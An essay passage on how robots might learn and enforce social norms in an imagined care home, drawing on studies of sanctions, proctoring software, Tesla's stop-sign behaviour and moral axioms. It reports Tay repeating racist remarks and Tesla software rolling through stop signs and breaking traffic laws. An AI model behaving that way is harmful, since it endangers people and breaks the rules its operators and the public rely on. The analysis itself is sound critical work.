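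Scheutz and Little's recent paper *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* starts from the opposite default to the ownership robot. It treats an action as obligatory if it is the only one anybody has taken in a given situation, and any action nobody has taken as forbidden "unless there is explicit instruction or evidence to the contrary". When the learner sees someone do something else in that situation, it reclassifies both actions as permitted.

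Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket, using 1,000 recordings of a trained program walking to the shopping baskets. The learner inferred an obligatory direction of travel for 278 of the 349 squares where it had something to learn. The researchers acknowledge that these "obligations" may only be the best moves. They wanted to let a robot practise a task without breaking any norms. Excessive caution does little harm for that purpose, and the constrained learner completed the walk nearly every time from the start of training.

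In the full shopping task, the learner concluded from two recorded trips that shoppers must get a basket, pick up items, pay and leave. It treated taking a basket and paying as the same kind of obligation. In a real shop, a customer who carries her milk to the till without a basket will probably attract no comment, while one who walks out without paying will. The method cannot use this difference, because it learns only from demonstrations by agents that it assumes are following the norms. A departure changes its conclusions in the same way whether or not anyone objects. The clause about explicit instruction would allow for objections, but the experiments did not use any.

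### Where sanctions mislead

Objections are much less reliable in ordinary life than in NormGym. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* reports a field experiment on passengers' responses to small and large violations. Passengers felt more strongly about the large violation and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. But only about 14 to 15% of the 404 violations compared drew a direct reaction, and large violations were no more likely to draw one than small ones, nor were the reprimands noticeably harsher. This is a problem for any method that uses the severity of people's reactions to estimate how strongly a group demands something.

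At that rate, people would leave a departure from a real obligation unchallenged about 85% of the time. Five unchallenged departures would then only halve the odds that the behaviour is obligatory, and the robot would need 32 of them to reach the factor of 88. Passengers are mostly strangers, so people who eat together every day may be more outspoken, but they may also be more anxious to keep the peace.

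Some people who object to a violation do so out of the robot's sight. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) recorded how 257 people responded to violations in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*. People were more likely to confront the offender if they were the victim or had more power, and more likely to gossip if they had less power or the violation was severe. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* explains that gossip and exclusion lower the risk of retaliation because people can avoid dealing with the offender directly.

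In a care home, silence is therefore weakest as evidence where one person depends on the other. A resident may tell Ben that he is in her chair, but say nothing to the carer who dresses her every morning and complain to her daughter later. Suppose that residents let 95% of carers' violations pass without a visible objection. Five silences would then reduce the odds of an obligation by a factor of less than 1.2. A robot that applied the figures for residents' seating to staff conduct would conclude far too quickly that nobody minded.

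Objections can also be misleading, because people may react to behaviour that is merely odd. If Ada sits by the door and someone calls out, "What are you doing over there?", the speaker may be enforcing a rule, joking or worrying that she feels unwell. Suppose residents comment on a fifth of all harmless departures from habit, and the robot counts every comment as an objection. An objection would then be only three times as likely under an obligation as under a habit, instead of 30 times.

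People interpret a reprimand partly by considering who gave it. In the experiments in *What people learn from punishment*, participants saw an authority punish someone, and their conclusions about the act depended on whether they thought the authority cared about justice. They also judged the authority's motives by whether the punishment was proportionate to the wrong. A robot could reason similarly about a resident who complains about everything. It could also watch how the others at the table respond. On Hart's account, as Shapiro explains it, people who accept a rule do not criticise those who enforce it. So if Ada's neighbours tell the man to leave her alone, his objection is better evidence of a personal dislike than of a rule.

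In many places, a robot has no departures from the common behaviour to learn from. NormGym's learning phase always includes a violator, but nobody will arrange one for a robot in a corridor where every carer knocks. The robot could ask people whether they would object, though surveys have their own difficulties. It could also try something different itself, such as asking Ada whether she would like her tray at another table today. That would be reasonable for lunch seats, provided that she is free to refuse, but not for knocking, because entering a bedroom unannounced to test people's reactions would itself invade somebody's privacy. People may also be more or less forgiving of a robot's mistakes than of a colleague's, so their reaction to the robot would not necessarily show what they demand of each other.

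Even a robot that interpreted every sanction correctly would learn only what the group demands. Seven of NormGym's 50 norms depend on an agent's social group, shown by shirt colour. Some assign each group its own door or its own part of the seating area, and one forbids members of different groups to occupy the same zone at the same time. Li and colleagues chose these rules because they are arbitrary, and do not recommend them. But an agent gets full marks for inferring from the red Xs that the orange, green and blue groups must sit apart, and for following that rule.

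## Enforcing habits and penalising unusual behaviour

A robot that has learned a rule can conform to it, expect people to follow it, or enforce it by reacting when they don't. A false rule does more harm when the robot applies it to people than when only the robot follows it.

### One false rule, put to three uses

Suppose the care-home robot has wrongly concluded that residents must keep their usual seats at lunch. It conforms by leaving each resident's tray at their usual seat. If Ada sits by the door one day, the robot leaves her soup at her usual place by the window and she has to ask for it, which is a minor nuisance.

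The robot may also expect Ada to be at the window, either as a prediction or as a requirement. A prediction needs no rule, because it makes sense to look for her there first when her tablets are due, whether she sits there out of habit or duty. If the robot requires her to be there, it records her move as a violation. The record doesn't affect Ada until somebody reads it, but a manager who sees that she was "out of place" four times in a week might take this as a sign of confusion.

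To enforce the rule, the robot would have to tell Ada, in front of the whole table, that her place is by the window. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response* (2022) uses politeness theory, a linguistic theory of how people avoid giving offence, to explain why this could offend her. Calling out a violation makes the person look bad in front of others and seems like an attempt to control her. The paper therefore argues that a robot's response should be proportionate, so that the good it might do matches the offence it might cause. Ada has broken no rule, so even a gentle reminder is out of proportion.

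### How much evidence a correction needs

If mistakes cost more in enforcement, it seems reasonable to require stronger evidence for it. Let p be the robot's degree of belief that a rule exists, a the cost of acting on the rule if it doesn't exist, and b the cost of ignoring it if it does. Acting on the rule has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × a < p × b, or p > a/(a + b).

The costs in this table are invented.

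| Use of the rule | Cost of acting on a false rule (a) | Cost of ignoring a real rule (b) | Act if belief exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Enforcing | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the robot itself follows a rule that doesn't exist, it occasionally misplaces a tray, but if it ignores a real one, it could serve Ada in a chair that everyone regards as Ben's. Enforcing a nonexistent rule on others embarrasses Ada, while staying silent about a real one does little harm because a resident who minds can speak up.

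After Ada had sat in the same chair for ten lunches, the robot's belief in an obligation was 0.18, high enough for it to keep taking her tray to the window but too low for it to correct anyone. If an objection from another resident is 30 times as likely under an obligation as under a habit, one objection would raise the belief to 0.87, just below the 0.9 threshold for correcting people. A second, independent objection would raise it above the threshold. If residents often comment on harmless departures, so that an objection is only three times as likely under an obligation, it would take four objections to pass the threshold.

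Enforcement does not always need the stronger evidence. During a stomach bug outbreak, a carer who forgets to wash her hands could infect a whole dining room, while an unnecessary reminder takes a few seconds of her time. If missing a needed reminder is 20 times as bad as giving an unnecessary one, the robot should speak once it thinks the probability of a hand-washing rule is above 1/21, or about 5%. But the reason to speak is then the risk of infection, which the robot can mention without claiming that anyone has broken a rule.

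One objection to the proposal is that visible conformity already puts pressure on people. If the robot leaves Ada's soup at the window, she has to sit there, carry it across the room or ask for help. The other residents also see where the robot puts the trays, and Deutchman and colleagues found that people tend to infer approval from what is common.

This is a good objection to the low threshold for conforming, at least where conforming limits other people's choices. The threshold should depend on how hard the robot makes it for people to do something else. By that standard, putting Ada's lunch at an empty chair is already a mild form of enforcement. The robot could instead wait until she has sat down and then bring her tray, which would put no pressure on her.

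### How people judge a robot's rebukes

*We Don't Ask Such Things*, by Mott, Smith and colleagues, is a recent study of robots that correct people. The researchers showed 200 online participants short videos in which two people, Sam and Riley, build circuits with a robot that keeps score and gives out their payment codes. When Sam leaves the room, Riley asks the robot to do something improper, from tampering with the payment codes to playing a prank on Sam. The robot answers in one of four styles. The table shows participants' average ratings of its answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

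| Style of reply | Appropriate | Likely to be effective |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and blunt | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Direct, formal and respectful of rules | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Informal and friendly | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Vague hint | 5.14 | 4.05 |

The two direct styles did better on both measures, as they had in an earlier experiment with 31 students. If direct rebukes are more effective, they would also be more effective when the robot is wrong. Ada could ignore a vague remark about how nice the window is, but "Please return to your own seat" would be harder to ignore.

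Participants thought tampering with the payment codes was very wrong (6.5 out of 7) and the prank much less so (3.6). On a scale where 4 meant the reply's harshness matched the request, the replies averaged 2.8 for the tampering (too polite) and 3.9 for the prank. A reply that suits a prank would presumably be too harsh for a change of seat, but the experiment included no harmless behaviour. Participants also watched someone else receive the rebuke, which is probably less unpleasant than receiving it.

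Many of the participants' written comments concerned power. Some asked whether the robot had authority over Sam and Riley, could punish them, or would report them to a supervisor. These questions matter in a care home too. If Ben tells Ada to move, she can argue with him, but if a machine that reports to the staff tells her to move, she may take it as an instruction.

Mott and colleagues argue that a robot that fails to respond may seem to approve of harmful conduct, which is a real drawback of staying silent. In their scenario, however, the robot could comply with the norm just by refusing to change the codes, and the rebuke was an additional step. A robot may be sure enough of a norm to refuse a request without being sure enough to rebuke the person who made it.

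### Real rules and their exceptions

A robot can be wrong to correct someone in a particular case, even if the rule is real and the robot has good evidence for it. Suppose the residents demand that nobody start eating until everyone at the table has a plate. The robot has recorded hundreds of lunches at which they waited, and has heard them scold people who didn't.

One day Ben, who has diabetes, starts his soup early because his blood sugar has dropped. The robot's rule doesn't include the reason for waiting, so the robot reminds him to wait. The others at the table would see at once that this is a mistake. They wait so that nobody sits without food while the rest eat, and none of them would want Ben to risk fainting to be polite.

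If a designer added an exception for low blood sugar, the robot would still make the same mistake with a resident whose taxi to hospital leaves in ten minutes, or with one who has dementia and becomes frightened when she can see food but may not touch it. These cases have little in common that a camera could detect. In each, the harm of waiting outweighs the value of the courtesy, but the robot can only work this out if it knows why people wait. The purpose also explains why a resident whose plate is late can tell the others to go ahead, since they were waiting for her sake.

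Arnold and Scheutz (2023) use the term "spirit" for this often unstated understanding of how a norm applies. In one of their examples, shoppers who keep queueing after the fire alarm sounds are oblivious rather than compliant. People can also follow the letter of a norm and miss its spirit. A man who keeps interrupting a discussion is told to stop talking, and when the moderator later invites him to comment, he shakes his head with his lips pressed together. He has obeyed the instruction, but everyone will think he is being childish.

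A robot can cause harm by following a norm while ignoring its spirit. Arnold and Scheutz describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped at a pedestrian crossing, apparently because of the traffic light, and stood in the middle of the dropped kerb, blocking a wheelchair user who was trying to get off the road. The robot was right to wait for the light, but it waited in the wheelchair user's only way through.

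A robot that learns only from typical cases is unlikely to acquire this understanding, because in a typical case the letter and the spirit of a norm require the same thing. Praise and blame might not help, since people can give either without a reason. Arnold and Scheutz also doubt that a system could learn the spirit of "wait for your turn" from people's comparisons of different actions, and ask whether it would take a hundred examples, a thousand, or more.

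They were writing in 2023, and a current language model could probably explain why people wait for each other at meals. This could prevent the mistake with Ben if the robot considers the explanation before it speaks. But general knowledge of table manners cannot establish what these particular residents demand, and a plausible purpose could make an imaginary rule more convincing. For example, a model could easily suggest that fixed seats help residents with dementia feel secure, even if nobody in the home had thought of this.

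*Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) argues that autonomous agents must respect norms but also deviate from them when following them blindly would make things worse. A robot that is allowed to deviate should let people do the same. It could ask Ben whether he is all right, giving him a chance to explain, instead of telling him to wait.

Accepting explanations is also risky, because people sometimes give reasons in bad faith. Arnold and Scheutz point to research on how offenders excuse themselves, for instance by claiming that nobody was hurt or that they were serving a higher purpose. A robot that accepted every excuse could not enforce anything. A false excuse hardly matters at lunch, where the worst result is that somebody eats early, but it matters more if a visitor uses one to get into the medicine cupboard.

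A robot may also enforce a real rule on people who never accepted it. Coggins and Steinert give the hypothetical example of a company in western Europe that wants a robot receptionist. It asks people who know the service industry which norms the robot should follow, and most of those it consults are Christian or irreligious western Europeans. They include the expectation that visitors uncover their faces indoors, so the robot politely asks people to take off sunglasses and scarves. Most visitors do so without a thought, but a Muslim woman may feel that the robot and its owners have disrespected her. (Coggins and Steinert refer to a hijab, which normally leaves the face visible, so the example works better with a niqab.)

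Surveying a thousand more people from the same background would not correct this error. The company could become almost certain that those people expect visitors to uncover their faces, but it would learn nothing about what this visitor accepts. To justify correcting her, the robot would need evidence that the rule applies to her. If the rule's purpose is to let staff identify visitors, she might be willing to show her face to a female member of staff in private. A robot that knew only the rule against covered faces would have no reason to suggest this.

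### Judging facts and judging violations

Anyone who applies a rule must decide whether a particular case breaks it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people make this decision differently from how they judge the facts the rule depends on.

The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for a block of flats and guidelines for online comments. Each rule listed three features, any one of which would break it. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, poorly groomed or apparently aggressive. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule, and 3,373 people took part in labelling them. Some participants did not see the rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a yes to any of the three as a violation. Other participants read the rule and said whether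 the item broke it. Each item received 20 labels under each set of instructions.

Logically, the two methods should yield the same number of violations. In all four settings, though, people found fewer when they judged violations directly. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Telling the first group about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap.

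The difference carried over to machine-learning models. In all four settings, those trained on factual answers wrongly reported violations more often than those trained on direct judgements. For online comments, the rates at which the two kinds of model predicted violations differed by 13.5% when the comment mentioned men and by 14.6% when it mentioned women. Training a small language model on direct judgements instead of factual answers improved its accuracy on comments by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model and keeping the factual answers.

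The factual labels that Balagopalan and colleagues call "descriptive" are unrelated to descriptive norms. They record whether a particular dog is large, not whether most dogs are. The study concerns how a known rule is applied, so it does not test the earlier stage, at which people or models might mistake common behaviour for a rule.

For a robot, this adds a second source of error. Suppose it is 95% sure that residents must wait for each other before eating, and 90% sure that what Ben did would break such a rule. If these judgements are independent, the probability that he has broken a real rule is only about 86%, which is below the 90% threshold. A robot that checks only whether the rule exists would speak up when it shouldn't.

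The participants seemed to give the item the benefit of the doubt when they judged violations. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that this may be because a factual mistake only misdescribes the world, while wrongly finding a violation could harm somebody. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, people apply a higher standard of evidence to accusations than to descriptions, even when the rule is fictional and nobody faces punishment. A system meant to reproduce people's judgements would need to be trained on those judgements, even if these participants were too lenient and the factual labels were more accurate.

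### Exam software that looks for unusual behaviour

The program Proctorio monitors students through their webcams, microphones and keyboards during online exams. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, explain that it detects "abnormalities" by comparing each student's behaviour with the group average. Teachers choose which abnormalities count, including those in typing, scrolling, noise, and head and eye movements. The default settings leave out most of these but include how long the student takes and when she starts and finishes. For each student, the teacher receives the number of abnormalities and a suspicion level from 0 to 100.

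Unlike the dining room, an exam has a real rule against cheating. The software treats unusual behaviour as evidence of cheating. This evidence is weak, because a student who reads slowly may take longer than the rest of the class. And if the whole class cheated in the same way, nobody would differ from the average.

Bergmans and colleagues tested the software on 30 computer science students at the University of Twente, asking six to cheat and five others to act nervously. It identified none of the cheats. It also classified no honest student as suspicious, although it flagged many of them for an irregular screen resolution. The test was small, and the cheats were unusually skilled.

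In a letter to US senators, Proctorio (2021) wrote that instructors and administrators judge exam integrity from evidence that people can review. On this account, the software provides the expectation and staff enforce it. Proctorio adds that the suspicion level depends on settings that administrators choose. But the University of British Columbia's Learning Technology Hub (2019) reported that instructors complained most about ineffective flagging, which seemed hard to adjust so that it would pick out genuinely suspicious behaviour.

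Human review is also less independent of the software than it sounds. The reviewers at Twente found watching whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the moments the software had highlighted. They caught one of the six cheats and suspected one honest student. Bergmans and colleagues cite advice from another Dutch university that staff should always review the 20% of students with the highest suspicion levels. Under this policy, some students would be reviewed even in a class where nobody cheated.

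*Our Bodies Encoded*, an essay in Hybrid Pedagogy, objects that developers of test-monitoring systems decide which bodies and behaviours are "normal". It estimates, from conversations with company representatives, that Proctorio and ProctorU together ran about four million algorithmically monitored tests in 2018. At that scale, even a small rate of false flags would affect many students.

Monitoring can affect students who are never flagged. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, a survey of 237 US undergraduates who took exams through Proctorio, found that students worried about being wrongly flagged. Generally more anxious students were also more anxious about proctoring, so the software may not be the only cause of their worry. Most students at Twente believed that proctoring would deter cheating, even though the program caught none of it. Proctoring might also deter students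 from looking away from the screen to think.

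## Bad customs that people tolerate

A robot that never mistakes a habit for a rule can still behave badly, because the people it learns from may mistreat someone or expect others to. How it should respond to a bad custom depends partly on what keeps the custom going.

### What keeps a bad custom going

In the imagined care home, staff talk over residents with dementia, although no member of staff thinks they should. Nobody would criticise a carer who stopped to speak to Edith, one of these residents. Staff carry on because it is quicker, and because anyone who wanted to end the custom would have to correct their colleagues. No norm requires the custom, so a robot that asks a carer whether Edith wants tea, while Edith sits in front of it, is only copying a common fault.

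Other bad customs survive because people misjudge what the others think, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Suppose the night staff wake every resident at six to have them all dressed when the day shift arrives. Every carer thinks this is unkind, but each believes the others would call her lazy if she let people sleep.

In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked 132 Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable the average student felt, on a scale from 1 to 11. The students rated their own comfort at 5.3 on average and the average student's at 7.0. When Prentice and Miller followed another group through a semester, the men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. Some students may have understated their comfort to look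 responsible. Their own ratings averaged close to the middle of the scale, so the study shows that students misjudged each other but doesn't show that most of them hated the drinking.

Hubert O'Gorman found a similar error about a much more serious matter in *Pluralistic Ignorance and White Estimates of White Support for Racial Segregation* (1975). In a 1968 US survey, 18% of white respondents favoured strict segregation, but 47% thought that most white people did. A robot that asked white people what their neighbours wanted would have greatly overestimated support for segregation. But many other respondents chose "something in between" segregation and desegregation, so correcting this mistake would not have been enough to produce a just arrangement. The figures also left out the views of Black Americans, who suffered most from segregation.

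Whether the six o'clock start is a norm depends on the definition used. It qualifies under Bicchieri's, because each carer complies on the condition that the others do so and expect it of her, and she believes that they do. Brennan and his co-authors would say there is no norm, because hardly anyone thinks that carers ought to wake people at six. The robot can help without settling this. It could offer the carers an anonymous poll and show them the totals. A carer who learns that her colleagues would also rather let people sleep loses her main reason for waking them.

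A poll would not change a norm that people sincerely support. Suppose Ruth and Joan have lived together for forty years and hold hands in the lounge. Most of the other residents believe, and say, that two women should not do this, though they don't mind when a husband and wife do. A poll would confirm that the residents disapprove. If the robot reports that they have a norm against it, its report is accurate, but the norm is unjust.

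### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla's driving software is a real case of a machine doing something that many people do but the law forbids. At some American junctions, every approaching road has a stop sign, and every driver must stop completely. In October 2020, Tesla released a version of its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" software that could roll through these junctions at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

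Tesla described the function in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The car would roll through a junction only if the driver had enabled the function, the car was already moving slowly, and it had a good enough view of the junction. It also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the function in a recall that covered 53,822 vehicles. It knew of no collisions or injuries that the function had caused.

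Tesla's engineers had programmed this behaviour. People at the company decided that rolling through was acceptable and specified when the car should do it; the cars did not pick up the idea from other drivers. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. In a filing, Tesla acknowledged that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

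In 2023, Musk demonstrated a version of Tesla's self-driving software that learned much more from human driving. According to InsideEVs, he claimed that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that". The new version used a neural network. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as relayed by Teslarati, the network began to perform well after training on more than a million video clips. Isaacson also reported that officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human habits that blur traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

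During the demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla engineer, said only 0.5% of people in the company's data stopped at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

The car had probably learned to do this, since so little of its behaviour came from hand-written rules, but one failure in a demonstration doesn't establish the cause. If Tesla's figure is correct, only one driver in 200 came to the full stop that the law requires. A program that learned from frequency alone would therefore almost never stop fully, so Tesla had to add a requirement that most drivers in its recordings did not follow. Tesla could remove the earlier rolling stop by switching off a function, but the learned one had no separate function to switch off.

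Wider complaints have followed. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reported that the regulator was investigating 62 complaints about Teslas breaking traffic laws, including by running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition from September 2026 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. Neither document establishes whether Tesla programmed the behaviour or the cars learned it. Imitation would be a more plausible explanation for speeding than for driving on the wrong side of the road, because many more people speed.

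Rolling through a stop sign, like talking over Edith, is common, but other people do not generally demand it. Unlike talking over Edith, it has some defenders. If Musk was right that it is safe when nobody is near, the practice is illegal but mostly harmless. Watching more drivers do it would not show whether he was right, because that depends on how often it causes a crash.

### Should a robot follow the norms in force?

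A designer might justify having a robot follow a norm, N, with this argument:

1. N is in force here.
2. A robot should follow the norms in force where it works.
3. So the robot should follow N.

The argument does not support talking over Edith, because no norm requires it and line 1 is false. Line 1 is true for the norm against Ruth and Joan holding hands, so whether the argument supports that norm depends on line 2.

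Line 2 is plausible because it so often gives the right answer. A robot that follows it will knock on doors, wait its turn and keep its voice down at night. But the robot will also uphold the norm against Ruth and Joan. Someone could limit line 2 to norms that are not unjust, but then the robot would need a way to tell which norms are unjust, and it could not tell this from the fact that a norm is in force.

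Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that a machine cannot learn what is right just by observing what people do or value. They call the attempt a naturalistic fallacy because it tries to derive an "ought" from an "is". One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. Users made these remarks, but that was no reason to think Tay should.

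Adding a general premise, such as "machines ought to have our values no matter what", would make the argument from common behaviour to obligation valid, but it is unclear what facts could justify that premise. If the designer defends it with a moral reason instead, she has accepted that observation is not enough.

They also don't think designers could solve the problem by having robots learn only from good people. Research on "bounded ethicality" shows that people often act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, for example by favouring their own group. Studies have found that professional ethicists' intuitions are about as vulnerable to bias as other people's. Designers would also need a moral standard to decide whose behaviour was good enough to copy.

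### Moral tests with factual answers

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid, in which moral principles determine what a plan of action must satisfy, and observation helps determine whether it does. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier distinguished "mimetic" from "anchored" ways of giving machines values. The 2021 version uses three tests:

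- **Generalisation:** you must be able to believe that your reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons did the same.
- **Utility:** no other ethical action available to you would do more good overall.
- **Autonomy:** your plan must not conflict with somebody else's ethical plans without her informed consent.

An ambulance driver might use her siren on every trip because it gets her there sooner. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and her reason would no longer hold. Her plan would then be wrong under the generalisation principle. A machine could investigate whether drivers really would ignore the sirens, since that is a question of fact.

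The carers' plan might be "When it is quicker to settle something without Edith, I will talk over her." This passes the generalisation test, because talking over residents would still be quicker if every carer did it. To pass the utility test, it must satisfy

u(C, A) ≥ u(C, A′)

for every ethical alternative A′. Here C is the carer's reasons, A is talking over Edith, and u is the total expected benefit to everyone affected. If speaking to Edith takes a few more seconds but spares her real distress, the plan fails. It may also fail the autonomy test if Edith intended to choose her own clothes and the carers choose them for her. A robot could help with the facts by recording whether Edith turns away when people talk over her, or tries to answer.

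Local expectations can also affect which action does the most good, though they don't by themselves settle what is right. Kim and colleagues observe that in some parts of the world drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and others make room because they expect this. Where nobody expects it, the same move could cause a crash. Whether a rolling stop passes the utility test similarly depends largely on how many crashes it causes and how much time it saves.

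These tests are more useful than telling a robot to be good, but they also need to be justified. Kim and colleagues explain why they find the principles reasonable but do not try to prove them. The results can also depend on how the robot describes a person's reasons. The method requires explicit rules for morally relevant decisions, which a robot that learns by imitation may not have. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers could derive approximate rules from such a system.

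### Principles that training cannot overturn

Olson calls a related task the "norm grounding problem". A machine that has learned a norm only from people has to justify the norm by linking it to a basic moral principle, or to another norm it has already justified. This should fail for a convention such as wearing a suit to a meeting, because only other people's expectations support it. Olson argues that a machine that learns true moral beliefs from its training data alone has been lucky, because the opposite data would have taught it the opposite beliefs.

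Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a program that tries to link actions to five moral axioms. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping them. If someone tells the program that kicking a dog is good, it uses its general knowledge to infer that kicking a dog harms another agent, and rejects the lesson. When it cannot link an action to an axiom, it accepts what its teachers tell it.

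The program was given a version of the reversed-label test that Olson had proposed, with examples from studies of how people distinguish morality from convention. In this "Inverted World", the teachers recommended hitting people and eating with one's fingers. The table shows how many of the 109 cases the program got right, either by rejecting the teachers' advice on a moral matter or by following it on a convention.

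| Type of case | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The program did badly on obligations because it derives rules about particular actions from general principles. A ban on harming others covers every way of harming them, including kicking, but a duty to help does not require every way of helping, so the program could not infer that people ought to share.

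The perfect score on prohibitions is encouraging, but the set-up favoured the axioms. Where the original studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that matched their principles. They also added some missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. A robot in a care home would have to recognise many kinds of harm that its designers had not anticipated.

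The program's response to the way staff treat Edith would depend on the information it had. If that included the fact that talking over people distresses them, the program could classify the custom as harm and reject it. If it included only the fact that speaking to Edith would help her, the program would probably accept whatever the staff taught it. Axioms can also make a program too strict. This one found a link between talking back to a teacher and harm, so it condemned behaviour that the researchers considered a matter of convention.

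### Reasons to follow custom anyway

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) are more sympathetic to convention in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They explain appropriate behaviour by the conventions of each situation, which people maintain by sanctioning one another. What is appropriate among friends may not be appropriate at work, and people are the ultimate judges of whether an AI system has behaved appropriately. A conventionalist could therefore share Olson's worry that moral axioms only reflect their designers' views. On this view, designers who installed such axioms in a care home's robots would be imposing one community's norms on another.

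This is a good reason for designers to be modest about their axioms, but it does not show that the robot should follow the residents. Ruth and Joan belong to several communities. Their neighbours may disapprove of them, while their friends, the nursing profession and the law support them. A conventionalist has to say whose conventions count, and cannot settle that by describing the conventions.

Edmund Burke gave a different reason to respect custom in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought each person's own stock of reason was small, and that people would do better to draw on what nations had accumulated over centuries. In the twentieth century, Friedrich Hayek argued similarly that customs can embody knowledge nobody can state, because groups keep practices that work without understanding why.

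A robot in a care home may notice that two carers always help one resident with his bath, even though one carer could manage. It might conclude that the second carer is wasting her time. But perhaps the resident once fell, and the staff who made the arrangement have since left. A robot that dropped every custom it could not justify would eventually drop one that was keeping somebody safe.

The argument is much weaker for the customs that hurt Edith, Ruth and Joan. A custom can last because it suits the people with the power to change it, even if it harms others. Staff get through their work faster by talking over Edith, and she cannot easily complain. The six o'clock start survives because the carers don't know what their colleagues think, so its survival isn't evidence of accumulated wisdom. Hayek also valued customs partly because people could break them when they had good reason, which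 allowed better ones to develop. His argument therefore gives little support for having a robot make everyone conform.

Another objection is that a machine that chooses among people's norms will be paternalistic, interfering with their choices for what it takes to be their own good. Suppose the residents have agreed to eat pudding before their main course. If the robot brings the vegetables first because it thinks this is healthier, they have every right to be annoyed. The custom affects only people who have accepted it, and they may value it for reasons the robot does not share.

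When a robot refuses to talk over Edith, it is avoiding harm to her, not paternalistically protecting the carers from their own choices. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, but that principle would not stop a robot from being polite to her. Following local norms can also be paternalistic, if staff decide which rules are good for the residents and have the robot enforce them.

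Letting the residents vote would avoid rule by the staff but could produce what Alexis de Tocqueville and Mill called the tyranny of the majority. If 51% of residents support a norm, the robot has to disappoint nearly half of them. Requiring 80% support would help with evenly divided questions, but it might not protect Ruth and Joan, because in a home of 40 people, 38 (95%) might vote against them. Mill warned that social pressure of this kind can be harder to escape than political oppression because it reaches so far into everyday life, and Ruth and Joan may have nowhere else to sit together.

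### A presumption in favour of local norms

As a compromise, the robot could presume that it should follow a norm in force unless there is enough evidence against doing so. Such evidence might show that the norm seriously harms somebody who has not agreed to it, treats people unequally without a good reason, or lacks the support that everyone assumes it has. This presumption differs from Judge Lachs's in the North Sea case, which concerned whether a rule existed.

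| Custom | Always follow norms in force | Apply moral principles directly | Presume in favour of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff talk over Edith | There is no norm to follow | Speak to Edith, because ignoring her hurts her | Speak to Edith, since the presumption covers only norms |
| Night staff wake everyone at six | Wake everyone, if this counts as a norm | Let people sleep unless there is a good reason to wake them | Offer the staff a poll, and meanwhile let anyone who objects sleep |
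| Residents object to Ruth and Joan holding hands | Uphold the norm | Leave them alone, because the norm is unfair | Leave them alone, because the unequal treatment defeats the presumption |

The presumption preserves much of the appeal of following custom. The robot would keep sending two carers to the bath until somebody found out why two went, and it would serve pudding first without an argument. Because the robot needs less evidence to refuse a request than to rebuke someone, if a resident asked it to tell Ruth and Joan to stop, it could decline without lecturing the resident about prejudice.

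The presumption still relies on moral principles, because the robot has to decide which harms are serious and which reasons for unequal treatment are good. Kim and colleagues are therefore right that observation alone is not enough. But the robot would need these principles only to recognise strong objections to a norm, not to justify every custom from first principles. People who disagree about morality in general may still agree that staff should not ignore Edith.

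More seriously, a presumption in favour of a norm puts the burden of proof on whoever objects to it. If the staff did come to insist on talking over Edith, she would have to show that it harmed her, although she may not remember an incident by the time someone asks about it. When the people affected cannot easily object, it would be fairer to make the norm's defenders justify it. The robot could also tell Edith's daughter or an independent advocate what it has seen, so that the staff are not the only ones to judge whether she minds.

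## Norms that are changing while the robot learns them

A robot that follows current norms by default must identify which norms are still current. In the imagined care home, staff are moving from surnames to first names, so most of the robot's log records a custom they are giving up.

### The first people to drop a norm

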